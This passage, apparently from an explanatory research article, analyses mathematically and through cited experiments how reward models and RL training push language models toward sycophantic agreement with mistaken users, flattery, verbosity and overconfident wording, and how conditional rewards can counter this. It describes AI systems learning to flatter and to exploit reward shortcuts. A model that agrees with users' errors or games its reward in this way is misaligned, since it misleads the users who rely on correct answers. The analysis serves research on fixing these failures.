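The denominator is there because an error of one percentage point changes the log-odds far more near 0 or 100 per cent than near 50. When the bias is mild, the guarantee requires a small average error. If the probabilities range from 10 to 90 per cent and $B$ is 0.138, the guarantee no longer applies once the average error exceeds 1.2 percentage points.

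Shapira and colleagues also measured the tilt in three public reward models trained on human comparisons. Their prompts were factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's earlier answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers by giving a model different hidden instructions. The agreeing answers had the higher average reward on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of prompts, and the largest reward model did no better than the smallest. Some of this tilt may come from style, because the instruction to support the user could also have made those answers more encouraging or less hedged.

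They conjecture that the tilt toward agreement is larger when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers, since that rater is certain to share the user's belief. Chatbot Arena data are consistent with this, as users there judge replies to their own messages and strongly prefer agreement with invalid moral claims, but nobody has isolated the effect.

### What comparisons can't settle

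The 57.6 per cent win rate in the worked example has many possible explanations. Raters might notice correctness 20 per cent of the time and value it at 2.0, notice it half the time and value it at 0.63, or always notice it and value it at 0.31. More comparisons of the same kind would make the estimate of the win rate more precise but could not distinguish these cases. A developer would need other evidence to tell them apart, such as how the choices change when raters receive the relevant facts.

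Features that usually occur together cause a similar problem. If the answer that agrees with the user is also correct in 95 of 100 comparisons, a reward model that scores only agreement and one that scores only correctness will rank the two answers differently in only five. Bhattacharjee and colleagues warn that comparisons in which users are mostly right could teach a model to associate agreement itself with reward.

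Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025), in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, describe a reward model's reliance on spurious features as shortcut learning. They divide the features a reward model can detect in an answer into spurious ones, which happen to accompany the chosen answers, and generalisable ones, which determine the answer's true quality. If most chosen answers in the training data agree with the user, a reward model can reduce its loss by rewarding agreement. Its accuracy then falls sharply on new comparisons where the better answer disagrees with the user.

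Testing the reward model on comparisons held back from training may not reveal the problem, because those comparisons usually contain the same coincidences as the training data. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) describes learned rewards that predict held-out preferences almost perfectly but lead to poor behaviour once a policy optimises them. The optimisation changes which situations occur, so the coincidences no longer hold.

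In some tasks, even perfect data would not be enough. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) presents a small decision problem in which people compare short segments of behaviour. A wrong reward function fits a complete, noise-free set of their preferences as well as possible, but maximising it leads to different behaviour from maximising the true one. This result concerns behaviour over many steps, so it is less relevant to raters who judge a complete chat answer.

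### Why networks learn some features more readily

When several features could explain the same choices, how the network learns affects which ones it uses. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes a feature's predictivity (how reliably it indicates the right label) from its availability (how easily a network can extract it from the input).

Researchers trained networks on artificial data with two features that each helped predict a label. The core feature was right 90 per cent of the time. The shortcut was right less often, but they made it more available by increasing its size in the input. Because the features were correlated, even an ideal classifier would have used the shortcut somewhat, so they measured how much more the networks relied on it than the ideal classifier did.

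The networks relied too heavily on the shortcut when it was 64 times as large as the core feature and right 85 per cent of the time, and deeper networks relied on it more. Linear models showed little of this bias, but a single hidden layer of nonlinear units was enough to produce it. An image classifier showed a similar bias when the two features were the colours of a circle and a square. It favoured the circle's colour when the circle took up more of the picture, even if the square's colour predicted the label better.

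Hermann and colleagues explain the bias with the neural tangent kernel, a mathematical approximation of how very wide networks learn. The kernel's eigenfunctions are separate patterns that a network can learn, each with an eigenvalue λ. In the simplest version, the error remaining on a pattern after training for time $t$ is proportional to $e^{-\lambda t}$, so the network learns patterns with a large λ first. A follow-up, *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026), measures a feature's availability in realistic datasets by how closely it matches the patterns with the largest eigenvalues.

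None of these experiments used a language reward model, but the features raters notice most easily, such as length and agreement, may also be the easiest for a network to extract. However, reward models start from language models that have already learned many facts, which may make correctness easier for them to extract than for an untrained network.

### Shortcuts measured in reward models

Small preferences among raters can become large ones in a reward model. According to earlier research summarised in *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026), the longer answer is chosen 56 to 63 per cent of the time in several public collections of comparisons, and the rewards given by models trained on these collections correlate strongly with length.

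The RM-Bench benchmark tests how much this matters when style and correctness conflict. It pairs a better answer with a worse one and rewrites each in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with headings and lists. The better answer has the more elaborate style in the Easy comparisons, the styles match in the Normal ones, and the worse answer has the more elaborate style in the Hard ones. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that ordinary Bradley–Terry reward models got right. The first model comes from Wang, Donoway and Murfet, and the other two come from *DynaCF* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026).

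| Reward model built on | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 87.6 | 70.6 | 42.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 91.3 | 74.4 | 41.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 90.3 | 76.6 | 49.8 |

On the Hard comparisons, all three models scored below the 50 per cent expected from random choice, though the third only just. Liu and colleagues also edited the chosen answers to remove surface features such as formatting and stock phrases while keeping their content. The edits often changed the reward model's margin considerably and sometimes reversed its preference.

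A preference for longer answers isn't always a mistake. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) points out that longer answers often contain more information, which explains some of the correlation between length and reward. It also cites evidence that the reward stops rising with length after roughly 100 tokens (words or word fragments).

Attempts to stop rewarding length can also go too far. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics problems. They compared the scores for a wrong answer with those for a correct one, in either a normal or a wordy version. An older model favoured wordiness. Several newer ones, whose developers had curated the training data to remove this bias, penalised wordiness and sometimes scored a concise wrong answer above a wordy correct one.

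Reward models also give higher rewards to confident wording. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) reports a test in which researchers added different confidence scores to the end of identical answers. Reward models gave higher rewards to the versions with higher confidence scores, whether people had chosen or rejected the answer. In Fein and colleagues' tests, adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to correct answers reduced the reward models' accuracy by an average of 22.6 per cent. When two answers were equally wrong, all five models gave the higher reward to the one without the hedge. Training on such rewards would encourage a model to stop expressing doubt, even when the doubt was justified.

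In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) looked for the origin of such preferences in the training data. In a sample of 2,500 comparisons, when only one answer used a list, it was chosen 65.5 per cent of the time, and when only one used technical jargon, it was chosen 54.4 per cent of the time. They then had a language model rewrite answers to exaggerate one feature at a time (length, lists, jargon, flattery or vagueness) and asked people and four reward models to choose between the versions.

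Across the five features, the average correlation between having more of a feature and being preferred was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for a reward model, so the reward models tended to favour things that people slightly disliked. They differed most from people on jargon and vagueness, and largely agreed with them on lists. Reward models and people preferred the flattering versions, which included lines such as "You're absolutely right to ask about exercise!", about equally often. People may dislike exaggerated rewrites more readily than the milder versions in ordinary answers, so the negative correlation may not apply to everyday use.

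Agreement with mistakes was more common in the tests by Fein and colleagues. They used only questions for which a reward model gave the correct option the highest score by itself, then added a suggestion from the user to the prompt. When the suggestion was wrong, the five reward models favoured it between 24 and 63 per cent of the time. A model from the Allen Institute for AI favoured correct suggestions 99.6 per cent of the time and wrong ones 58 per cent, so users' suggestions influenced its scores too much, but correctness still affected them.

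Fein and colleagues could largely isolate length and hedging as single directions in a reward model's internal activity, but not agreement. Their attempt to remove agreement with wrong suggestions also removed agreement with correct ones. Agreement also overlaps with other shortcuts. *Reward Bias Substitution* describes research in which a detector trained to recognise answers that exploited a reward model's preference for length also recognised answers that exploited its preference for sycophancy, and vice versa.

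The overlap may help explain a puzzling result in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026). A model trained directly on preference comparisons learned sycophantic agreement, even though the researchers found no clear examples of it in the data. Agreement of any kind was rare, and slightly rarer in chosen answers (5.93 per cent) than in rejected ones (6.41 per cent). The researchers suggest that many comparisons each carried a slight signal. If so, counting agreeing answers in a dataset is a poor way to predict what a model will learn from it.

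### AI models as raters

Developers can also use an AI model as the rater. It may well have learned that the police don't require a 24-hour wait, and it can check every answer without tiring, so it could notice more errors than a hurried crowdworker. But its preferences still affect the weights. Bharadwaj and colleagues gave their rewritten answers to three AI judges, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, all since replaced by newer models. The judges preferred the flattering version about 75 to 85 per cent of the time, compared with about 50 per cent for people.

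Written principles don't necessarily prevent this. In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) split Anthropic's constitution for Claude, a long document on how the model should behave, into 329 criteria. They had AI models score answers on 89 of these criteria and rank the answers using the constitution. Then they fitted a reward that was a weighted sum of the scores. To score sycophancy, the grader compared each answer with fresh answers to the same prompt with the user's opinion removed. The constitution discourages sycophancy, but the fitted weight on it was positive. Because the sum was explicit, the researchers could see this weight and change it.

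Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested whether a judge's instructions could introduce a preference for agreement without mentioning it. They began with 3,602 values that earlier researchers had identified in real conversations with AI, such as supportiveness, empathy and social harmony. They selected 20 that seemed likely to make a judge favour sycophantic answers, then had Claude Opus write a grading rubric for each. The request didn't mention sycophancy, but the rubric for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong", and the one for supportiveness penalised answers that challenged the user's position.

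For each value, they trained one copy of Llama 3.2 3B, a small Meta model, with a judge whose rubric stressed the value, and another with a judge whose rubric stressed its opposite. In each training step, the model wrote several answers to a prompt, the judge scored them, and the model became more likely to give those that scored above their average. After 1,000 steps, a separate grader checked how often each copy agreed with users when it shouldn't have.

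On average, the copies whose rubrics stressed the values agreed inappropriately 39.88 per cent of the time, compared with 36.93 per cent for those whose rubrics suppressed the values. The difference of 2.95 percentage points is small, but it was positive for all 20 values and largest for supportiveness, at 5.98 points. The average difference was 0.34 points after ten steps and grew throughout training. A model trained with a neutral judge agreed inappropriately 37.89 per cent of the time, so about two points of the difference came from stressing the values and one from suppressing them.

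These averages can't show how often ordinary rubrics encourage sycophancy, because the researchers chose the values for their tendency to encourage it. When they repeated the experiment with 20 values picked at random, stressing the value increased sycophancy for some and reduced it for others. The experiment also used only one small model and one training method. It does show that a judge can reward agreement while supposedly scoring for a quality that most people would want in an assistant.

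## Why optimisation moves the easiest feature first

Optimisation makes some of the policy's answers more common and others rarer, so a feature can move only if the answers differ in it. A large reward for answering in Latin would do little to a model that almost never writes Latin. Under light pressure, how far a feature moves depends on its weight in the learned reward multiplied by its variance among the policy's current answers.

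### Weight times spread

The derivation starts from the exact solution to the training objective, which multiplies each answer's old probability by $e^{\beta r}$. For a single prompt, with the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one,

$$\pi_\beta(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{base}}(y)\,e^{\beta r(y)}}{Z(\beta)}, \qquad Z(\beta) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}\big[e^{\beta r}\big].$$

When β is small, $e^{\beta r}$ is close to $1 + \beta r$, and $Z$ is close to $1 + \beta \bar r$, where $\bar r$ is the base policy's average reward. Dividing one by the other gives

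$$\pi_\beta(y) \approx \pi_{\text{base}}(y)\,\big[1 + \beta\,(r(y) - \bar r)\big].$$

An answer becomes more likely if its reward is above average and less likely if it is below. To find the new average of a feature $f$, multiply both sides by $f(y)$ and add up over all answers:

$$\mathbb{E}_\beta[f] \approx \mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}[f] + \beta\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\text{base}}(f, r).$$

The covariance is positive if answers with more of the feature tend to have higher rewards. Replacing the reward with its weighted sum of features splits the covariance into a part due to the feature's own weight and a part due to the other features that accompany it:

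$$\mathrm{Cov}(f_i, r) = w_i\,\mathrm{Var}(f_i) + \sum_{j \neq i} w_j\,\mathrm{Cov}(f_i, f_j).$$

If the features are uncorrelated, the sum on the right vanishes and

$$\text{shift in } f_i \;\approx\; \beta \times w_i \times \mathrm{Var}(f_i).$$

The easiest feature to move is the one with the largest product of weight and spread. For a yes/no feature present in a share $p$ of answers, the spread is $p(1-p)$. It is 0.25 when half the answers have the feature, 0.09 when a tenth do, and 0.0196 when one in fifty does.

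Length works slightly differently because it is a quantity rather than a yes/no feature. If answer lengths have a standard deviation of about 100 words and each word adds 0.002 to the reward, β = 1 lengthens the average answer by 0.002 × 100², or 20 words. If lengths follow a bell curve, this formula is exact at any pressure, because the whole curve shifts towards longer answers without getting narrower. A yes/no feature, by contrast, has less room to grow as it approaches 100 per cent.

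Optimisation can change a feature that the reward gives no weight to if that feature is correlated with one that is rewarded. If longer answers are usually more accurate, rewarding accuracy alone makes answers longer. Similarly, rewarding correctness increases agreement on prompts where the user is right.

### Two features under the same pressure

In the worked example, raters noticed errors only a fifth of the time, and their judgments produced a weight of 0.31 for correctness and 0.50 for agreement. Suppose a student asks for a proof of a difficult theorem and mentions that she finds her own notation the clearest. The base policy gets such proofs right 2 per cent of the time and, independently, agrees with such opinions 50 per cent of the time.

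Multiplying weight by spread gives 0.31 × 0.0196 = 0.006 for correctness and 0.50 × 0.25 = 0.125 for agreement, so agreement starts out moving about 21 times as fast as correctness. Its weight is only 1.6 times as large, and its larger spread accounts for the rest of the difference.

Optimisation multiplies the odds of each independent yes/no feature (the chance of yes divided by the chance of no) by exactly $e^{\beta w}$. At β = 1 the odds of a correct proof rise from 0.0204 to 0.0278, and the odds of agreement from 1 to 1.65. The table gives the resulting percentages, assuming the weights stay the same at every level of pressure.

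| β | Correct | Agrees |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 50.0 |
| 1 | 2.7 | 62.2 |
| 5 | 8.8 | 92.4 |
| 10 | 31.2 | 99.3 |
| 15 | 68.1 | 99.9 |

At β = 1, agreement gains 12.2 percentage points and correctness gains 0.7. Correctness would need a weight of about 2.1 to gain as much as agreement. If raters noticed every error, its weight would be 2.0, the full value they place on it, and it would gain 11.1 points. Agreement would still move slightly further, even though these raters value correctness four times as much as agreement.

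Correctness eventually catches up. From about β = 5.5 it rises faster than agreement, which by then has little room left to rise. But this late improvement depends on the reward model's scores staying reliable under strong optimisation, and they often don't.

### When agreeing means being wrong

The man with the missing brother can't get an answer that both agrees with him and is correct. Any gain for agreement is therefore a loss for correctness, and only the difference between the two rewards matters. The raters' choices gave the agreeing answer a reward 0.138 higher than the correct one.

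If the base policy agrees with him half the time, β = 10 multiplies the odds of agreement by $e^{1.38}$, or about 4. The policy then agrees 80 per cent of the time, and corrections fall from 50 to 20 per cent.

Correctness fell in this example even though it had a positive weight. A positive weight increases a feature only if the reward it adds exceeds the reward lost from whatever the feature excludes.

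### Exact results for any amount of pressure

Shapira and colleagues prove versions of these results that need neither small β nor a weighted sum. Let $g$ be any behaviour that can be measured in an answer, such as agreement. Their Theorem 1 gives the exact change:

$$\mathbb{E}_\beta[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}[g] = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\text{base}}\big(g,\,e^{\beta r}\big)}{Z(\beta)}.$$

Apart from the constant, the only difference from the approximation is that $e^{\beta r}$ replaces $r$ in the covariance. The exponential gives the highest rewards much more influence, and this effect grows with β.

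By Theorem 2, if the covariance between behaviour and reward is positive on average across a set of prompts, optimisation always increases the behaviour, at least up to some level of pressure. For a yes/no behaviour on one prompt, the covariance is positive exactly when answers with the behaviour have a higher average reward than answers without it. When the behaviour is agreeing with a mistaken user, the difference between those averages is the reward tilt.

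A further result, Corollary 2, separates the size of a change from its direction. Let $p_1$ be the share of base answers that agree and $p_0$ the share that don't, and let $m_1$ and $m_0$ be the average of $e^{\beta r}$ in each group. Then

$$\text{change in agreement} = \frac{p_1\,p_0\,(m_1 - m_0)}{Z(\beta)}.$$

For the missing brother at β = 10, $p_1$ and $p_0$ are both 0.5, $m_1$ is 3.97, $m_0$ is 1 and $Z$ is 2.49. The formula gives a rise of 30 points, as before.

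A model that almost always gives the same answer hardly changes, because the product $p_1 p_0$, which measures the spread of agreement, is close to zero. Suppose a base policy is so sure of the facts about missing persons that it agrees with the man only once in a thousand answers. The same reward at β = 10 again multiplies the odds by about 4, but agreement rises only from 0.1 to 0.4 per cent. Shapira and colleagues conclude that confident knowledge in the base policy practically eliminates the effect. This holds only while the reward gap is moderate, since a large enough gap multiplied by a large enough β can overcome any nonzero odds.

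The same pressure should therefore do the most damage on questions where the base policy has low confidence. Users are also likely to need a reliable answer most on these questions.

Their proofs also show how to extend the weight-times-spread rule to strong pressure. At every β, the rate at which a behaviour changes equals its covariance with the reward under the current policy. The ranking of features can therefore change during training, as it did at β = 5.5 in the table.

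### How a few extreme scores can reverse the direction

The exponential gives disproportionate weight to the highest rewards, so the average tilt doesn't always predict what strong pressure does. Shapira and colleagues construct a case in which every agreeing answer has a reward of 1, while a correcting answer usually has a reward of 0 and very occasionally a much higher one. Suppose one correction in a hundred scores 5 and the rest score 0. Corrections then average 0.05, compared with 1 for agreement, so weak pressure increases agreement. At β = 0.5, a policy that started from an even split agrees 60 per cent of the time.

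At β = 2 the model agrees only 3 per cent of the time. Optimisation has multiplied the probability of the rare corrections with a reward of 5 by $e^{10}$, about 22,000, and that of the agreeing answers by $e^2$, about 7.4. The direction of the change reverses just above β = 1.

If the two groups are swapped, so that corrections all score 1 and one agreeing answer in a hundred scores 5, a test of the average tilt would show that the reward model favours correction. But strong optimisation would still make the policy agree 97 per cent of the time. A reward model that overvalued the rare answer calling the man a hero for waiting could produce this pattern, and measuring the average reward of ordinary agreeing answers would give little warning of it.

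### Best-of-N and the ranking of answers

Best-of-N sampling depends only on how the reward model ranks the answers, not on how far apart it scores them. To describe it, Shapira and colleagues give each answer a quantile $U$, the share of the base policy's answers that score no higher. Their Theorem 3 is

$$\mathbb{E}_N[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}[g] = N\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\text{base}}\big(g,\,U^{N-1}\big).$$

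$U^{N-1}$ has the same role as $e^{\beta r}$ in Theorem 1. It is the probability that an answer beats the $N-1$ others drawn with it, and for large $N$ only answers near the top of the ranking have much chance of winning. The proof assumes that no two answers tie for the highest score.

The formula reproduces the earlier best-of-4 example, where the policy agrees half the time and every agreeing answer outscores every correction. Agreeing answers fill the top half of the ranking, so the average of $U^3$ is 0.469 for them and 0.031 for corrections. The covariance is 0.25 times the difference, or 0.109. Multiplying by 4 gives a rise in agreement of 43.75 percentage points, from 50 to about 94 per cent.

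It makes no difference to the ranking whether the reward model prefers agreement by 2 points or by 0.002. With the lead of 0.138, training would need a β of nearly 20 to reach 94 per cent. In practice other features also affect the ranking, so a small preference for agreement often doesn't change it, but it determines the order when responses are otherwise equal.

How much a feature varies between draws also matters. If the reward depended only on correctness, best-of-4 would raise the share of correct proofs from 2 to 7.8 per cent, because usually none of the four is correct. Reaching 94 per cent would take about 137 draws.

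Shapira and colleagues checked whether the tilt predicts the direction of change in real models. They split prompts in which the user was mistaken by whether a public reward model gave higher average scores to answers that agreed with the user or to answers that corrected them. Then they drew answers from a different model and used the same reward model to select among them. As $N$ grew, the selected answers agreed more often on prompts with a positive tilt and less often on prompts with a negative one. Some match was expected, since the same reward model measured the tilt and picked the answers. But the test also showed that a tilt measured on answers one model was instructed to write held for another model's ordinary answers.

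### How quickly training gets there

The exponential formula gives the end point of training, but real training approaches it in small steps and usually stops before reaching it. Each step adjusts the network in the direction that raises the average reward fastest. Differences in reward between answers limit how fast the average can rise. If we replace the feature $f$ with the reward in the derivation, we find that under light pressure the average reward rises by β times its variance.

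If the features are independent, the reward's variance is the sum of each feature's variance times its squared weight. In the example of the student's proof, agreement contributes 0.50² × 0.25 = 0.0625 and correctness contributes 0.31² × 0.0196 = 0.0019. About 97 per cent of the early rise in reward therefore comes from the model becoming more agreeable.

Razin and colleagues prove that low reward variance slows training, no matter how often the reward model ranks two answers correctly. For policy gradient methods, the usual reinforcement learning algorithms for language models, the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to the variance to the power of −1/3. Reducing the variance to a thousandth therefore makes the minimum time ten times as long, if everything else in the bound stays the same.

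A reward model can rank all answers perfectly while giving almost the same score to those the policy is likely to produce. The gradient is then close to zero, and Razin and colleagues show that it can't grow quickly during training. In a simplified setting where each possible answer has its own adjustable parameter, they prove that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slow to raise true quality, while training with an almost completely inaccurate one raises it quickly. This happens because the inaccurate model gives one good answer a much higher score than everything else, even though it ranks nearly all the other pairs wrongly.

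They tested the idea on Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model, and used a separate, stronger reward model to measure true quality by proxy. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of comparisons, and built a sixth that ranked every pair correctly but gave scores that were close together. On a common scale, the sixth model had a reward variance of 0.111, while one of the trained models had a variance of 0.630 but ranked pairs of the policy's own answers correctly only 66 per cent of the time.

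The perfectly accurate reward model, whose scores were squeezed into a narrow range, raised true quality much more slowly than less accurate ones. After one pass through the training prompts, the gain in true quality had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own answers. Its correlation with an average of variance and accuracy was highest, at 0.94. These correlations come from only a handful of reward models, one of them built to be accurate and slow, so the negative figure is weak evidence about accuracy in general.

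For the first couple of passes, training on an imperfect reward model could raise true quality faster than training on the true reward, but the advantage didn't last in longer runs.

High reward variance doesn't guarantee that training will improve true quality. Razin and colleagues also compared four public reward models, and the one with the highest variance for every starting policy produced the largest increase in its own score. But it was inaccurate, and true quality did not rise to match. The experiment didn't measure sycophancy or examine which features produced the variance, but variance from agreement speeds up training just as well as variance from correctness. A developer who picks a reward model for its quick early progress could be picking the one that responds most to features the policy can easily change.

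Best-of-N doesn't have this problem with speed. Razin and colleagues note that a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice for it, because it uses only the ranking.

### Why rare answers count for so little

Ordinary gradient training favours common features even more than the exact solution does. Suppose each yes/no feature has its own parameter, which sets its log-odds. Each training step changes the parameter in proportion to weight × spread. This shifts the feature's frequency by an amount that is again proportional to spread, so the overall rate is proportional to weight × spread². For the student's proof, agreement initially moves about 260 times as fast as correctness, compared with 21 times under the exact solution. A real network shares its parameters among many features, so the figure is only a rough guide.

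Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, study the same effect for whole answers. In the simplest version of their model, training changes the score that determines an answer's probability at the rate

$$\pi(y)\,\big(r(y) - \bar r\big).$$

An answer's influence on training depends on its current probability multiplied by how far its reward exceeds the average. Suppose the policy gives a bland, agreeing answer 40 per cent of the time, with a reward 0.2 above average, and an excellent correction once in a thousand times, with a reward 3 above average. The bland answer's influence is 0.08 and the correction's is 0.003. Training therefore makes the bland answer more common first, even though the correction's reward exceeds the average by fifteen times as much.

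As the bland answer spreads, it raises the average reward, and its own advantage shrinks. Shang and colleagues prove that the policy can then stay near such mediocre answers for an arbitrarily long time. Some reward-model errors are therefore useful. If the reward model underrates a mediocre answer that the policy often gives, the policy doesn't get stuck there and can find the better one sooner. Their proof assumes a simple policy with one prompt and exact gradients. In their experiments with language models, measures of reward-model quality that accounted for the policy's probabilities usually predicted the results better than plain accuracy did, though sometimes still weakly.

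In practice, training estimates the gradient from a sample of answers, which makes rare answers matter even less. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used algorithm, draws a group of answers to the same prompt and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. It then divides the difference by the group's standard deviation, which magnifies small differences but has no effect if every answer in the group has the same reward.

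When a policy that is right 2 per cent of the time is sampled in groups of eight answers, 85 per cent of groups contain no correct answer, so the model learns nothing about correctness from them. If half the answers show agreement, more than 99 per cent of groups contain both answers that agree and answers that don't, and the model can learn something about agreement from each of those groups.

Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, reports a real run that resembled this. A 32-billion-parameter model was learning competition mathematics from groups of eight answers, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. On about 70 per cent of its steps, every answer was wrong and the model did not change. Verma nearly stopped the run because it looked like a failure, but a check of the remaining steps showed an average reward of 0.48.

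### Rewards that compete in the same sum

Experiments with several separate rewards make the competition between features easier to see than it is inside one learned score. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, analyse what GRPO does when developers simply add the rewards together. If the rewards are uncorrelated, each one's correlation with the training signal is

$$\mathrm{Corr}(R_i, \text{signal}) = \frac{\sigma_i}{\sigma},$$

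where $\sigma_i$ is the standard deviation of that reward and $\sigma$ that of the total. Treating the two terms of the student example as separate rewards gives a correlation of 0.985 for agreement and 0.17 for correctness. The model receives a signal that is almost entirely about agreement.

Ichihara and colleagues trained models to translate English into easily readable Japanese, using the sum of an accuracy score and a readability score as the reward. For a small Llama model, readability rose from 0.67 to 0.90 while accuracy fell from 0.65 to 0.60. In one example, the model wrote simple English instead of Japanese and scored 0.99 for readability.

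Dividing each reward by its own standard deviation before adding them made their influence more equal. Readability then rose only to 0.69 and accuracy rose to 0.66. An AI judge preferred the resulting translations to the original model's 69 per cent of the time, compared with 36 per cent for the plain sum. The method needs separate rewards, so it cannot be applied to a reward model trained on preference comparisons, which gives a single number that already mixes agreement and correctness.

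Equal spread doesn't make rewards equally easy to raise, however. In *GDPO*, a study from NVIDIA, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) also scaled each reward separately and found that the easier one still rose first. They trained models on competition mathematics, with one point for a correct answer and one for keeping the response within 4,000 tokens. With both GRPO and their own method, GDPO, a 1.5-billion-parameter model was earning nearly all of the length reward after about 100 of 500 steps. Correctness fell during the same period and then recovered, more fully under GDPO.

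Liu and colleagues tried making the easy reward smaller when training a model with 7 billion parameters. They kept the weight on correctness at 1 and lowered the weight on length from 1 to 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25, then measured how often answers to problems from AIME, a difficult American school competition, exceeded the length limit. At 0.75 and 0.5, that rate changed by only 0.4 and 0.2 percentage points with GRPO, and by 1.3 and 0.6 points with GDPO. The model clearly began to exceed the limit more often only at 0.25.

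The exponential formula suggests why halving a weight has so little effect. The weight on a yes/no feature only determines how quickly the feature's rate approaches 100 per cent. In the student example at β = 10, halving the weight on agreement from 0.50 to 0.25 lowers the final rate only from 99.3 to 92.4 per cent.

Weight and spread don't fully explain this result. Before training, the larger model stayed within the limit on 14 per cent of its AIME answers and was right on 55 per cent, so correctness varied more overall. But the relevant spread is among answers to the same problem, which these averages don't show. For example, a model that always solves half the problems and never solves the others has no spread in correctness on any of them.

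Another likely reason is that stopping sooner works on every problem, whereas each correct solution takes different reasoning. The derivation treats each prompt separately, so it doesn't account for how readily learning from one prompt carries over to others. Agreeing with the user is also a habit that works on almost any prompt.

Format rewards often follow the same pattern. *COPO* (2025) describes models that quickly learn to lay out their answers as required while ignoring the quality of the reasoning. Once every answer in a group gets the same format reward, comparing them provides hardly any information and learning stops. Verma describes a model that gets a small reward for putting the answer in a box and a larger one for getting it right. If the problems are too hard for the model, the format reward climbs to its maximum while accuracy stays near zero.

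But correctness is sometimes easier to improve than format. In an experiment reported in *SAW* (2026), the reward for correctness levelled off quickly while the reward for format was still changing. Liu and colleagues trained a small model to call software tools, with a format reward of up to 1 and a correctness reward ranging from −3 to 3. Before training, the model followed the format less than 5 per cent of the time. Under a version of GRPO that didn't divide by the standard deviation, its correctness improved but it stopped following the format entirely. The format reward in that task had both the smaller scale and very little spread, so correctness should also move first according to the formula.

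### Paying for the easy feature only after the hard one

Instead of shrinking the easy reward, a developer can make it conditional. Under the rule that Liu and colleagues describe, the model earns the easy reward only if the harder one reaches a threshold $t$:

$$\text{easy reward paid} = r_{\text{easy}} \times \mathbf{1}\big[r_{\text{hard}} \ge t\big].$$

The last factor is 1 when the answer meets the threshold and 0 when it doesn't.

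Suppose the student's answer earns the 0.50 for agreement only when the proof is correct. Only 2 per cent of proofs are, so by the same covariance calculation, agreement's initial shift falls from 12.5 percentage points per unit of β to 0.25. The shift in correctness rises from 0.6 to 1.1 points, because the reward for agreement now also depends on a correct proof. Correctness is now the easier feature to move, even though the weights are the same.

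Liu and colleagues applied the rule to the 7-billion-parameter model, so that a short answer earned the length reward only if it was correct. The table compares the two versions of the reward under GDPO. Each cell gives the percentage of correct answers, with the percentage over the length limit in brackets.

| Test | Before training | Length always rewarded | Length rewarded only if correct |
|---|---|---|---|
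| MATH | 93.6 (26.0) | 93.9 (0.1) | 93.9 (1.4) |
| AIME | 55.4 (85.6) | 53.1 (0.2) | 57.7 (12.3) |
| AMC | 82.9 (57.2) | 84.0 (0.3) | 85.9 (3.8) |
| Minerva | 49.8 (41.8) | 53.8 (0.1) | 53.4 (1.0) |
| Olympiad | 58.2 (60.6) | 59.7 (0.4) | 60.8 (6.2) |

With the conditional reward, the model gained accuracy on AIME instead of losing it, and still wrote far fewer overlong answers than before training. It also responded more predictably when the researchers changed the weight on length. The gains in accuracy are modest. AIME has 30 problems, so the 4.6 points between the two versions amount to between one and two problems. With GRPO, far more answers ran over the limit under the conditional reward, and accuracy improved little on most tests.

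Verma used a smoother version of the rule for a model that searches for information before answering. The reward had been a sum of correctness and several measures of good searching, and the score did not fall as accuracy declined. Verma then multiplied the searching terms by a factor that is zero for a completely wrong answer, 0.31 for a half-right one and 0.73 for a fully right one, so good searching earned nothing if the answer was completely wrong.

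A condition of this kind fails if the model almost never meets it. Verma warns that when nearly every answer is wrong, the easy rewards never apply and the model has nothing to learn from. One suggested solution is to give credit for partly correct answers. Shang and colleagues found that this can backfire if the model is much more likely to produce partly correct answers than fully correct ones, because training then settles on the partly correct ones.

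Conditional rewards also need a reliable way to tell whether an answer is right. A program can check the answer to a maths problem. For the man whose brother is missing, the equivalent rule would reward agreement only when his belief was true, but four out of five raters in the worked example didn't notice that his belief was false.

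## When more optimisation makes answers worse

A poor proxy doesn't always make answers worse. The student who wants a proof and likes her own notation still gets better proofs if training also makes the model more likely to praise the notation, though optimising for agreement is wasted effort. But the man with the missing brother gets an answer that agrees with him instead of a correct one, so the same reward for agreement makes his answer worse.

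To see when a proxy is merely wasteful, write the reward as true quality plus an error, $r = V + X$. If the error is unrelated to quality among the base policy's answers, the factor that multiplies each answer's probability splits in two:

$$e^{\beta r} = e^{\beta V}\,e^{\beta X}.$$

Quality then rises with β exactly as it would without the error. The policy also favours answers whose errors happen to raise their score, which moves it further from the base policy without improving quality. Quality can fall only if something breaks this separation between quality and error. Features may conflict, as agreement and correctness do when the user is wrong, or draw on the same limited resource, such as the reader's time. Errors can also be so extreme that they outweigh everything else.

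### Extreme scores

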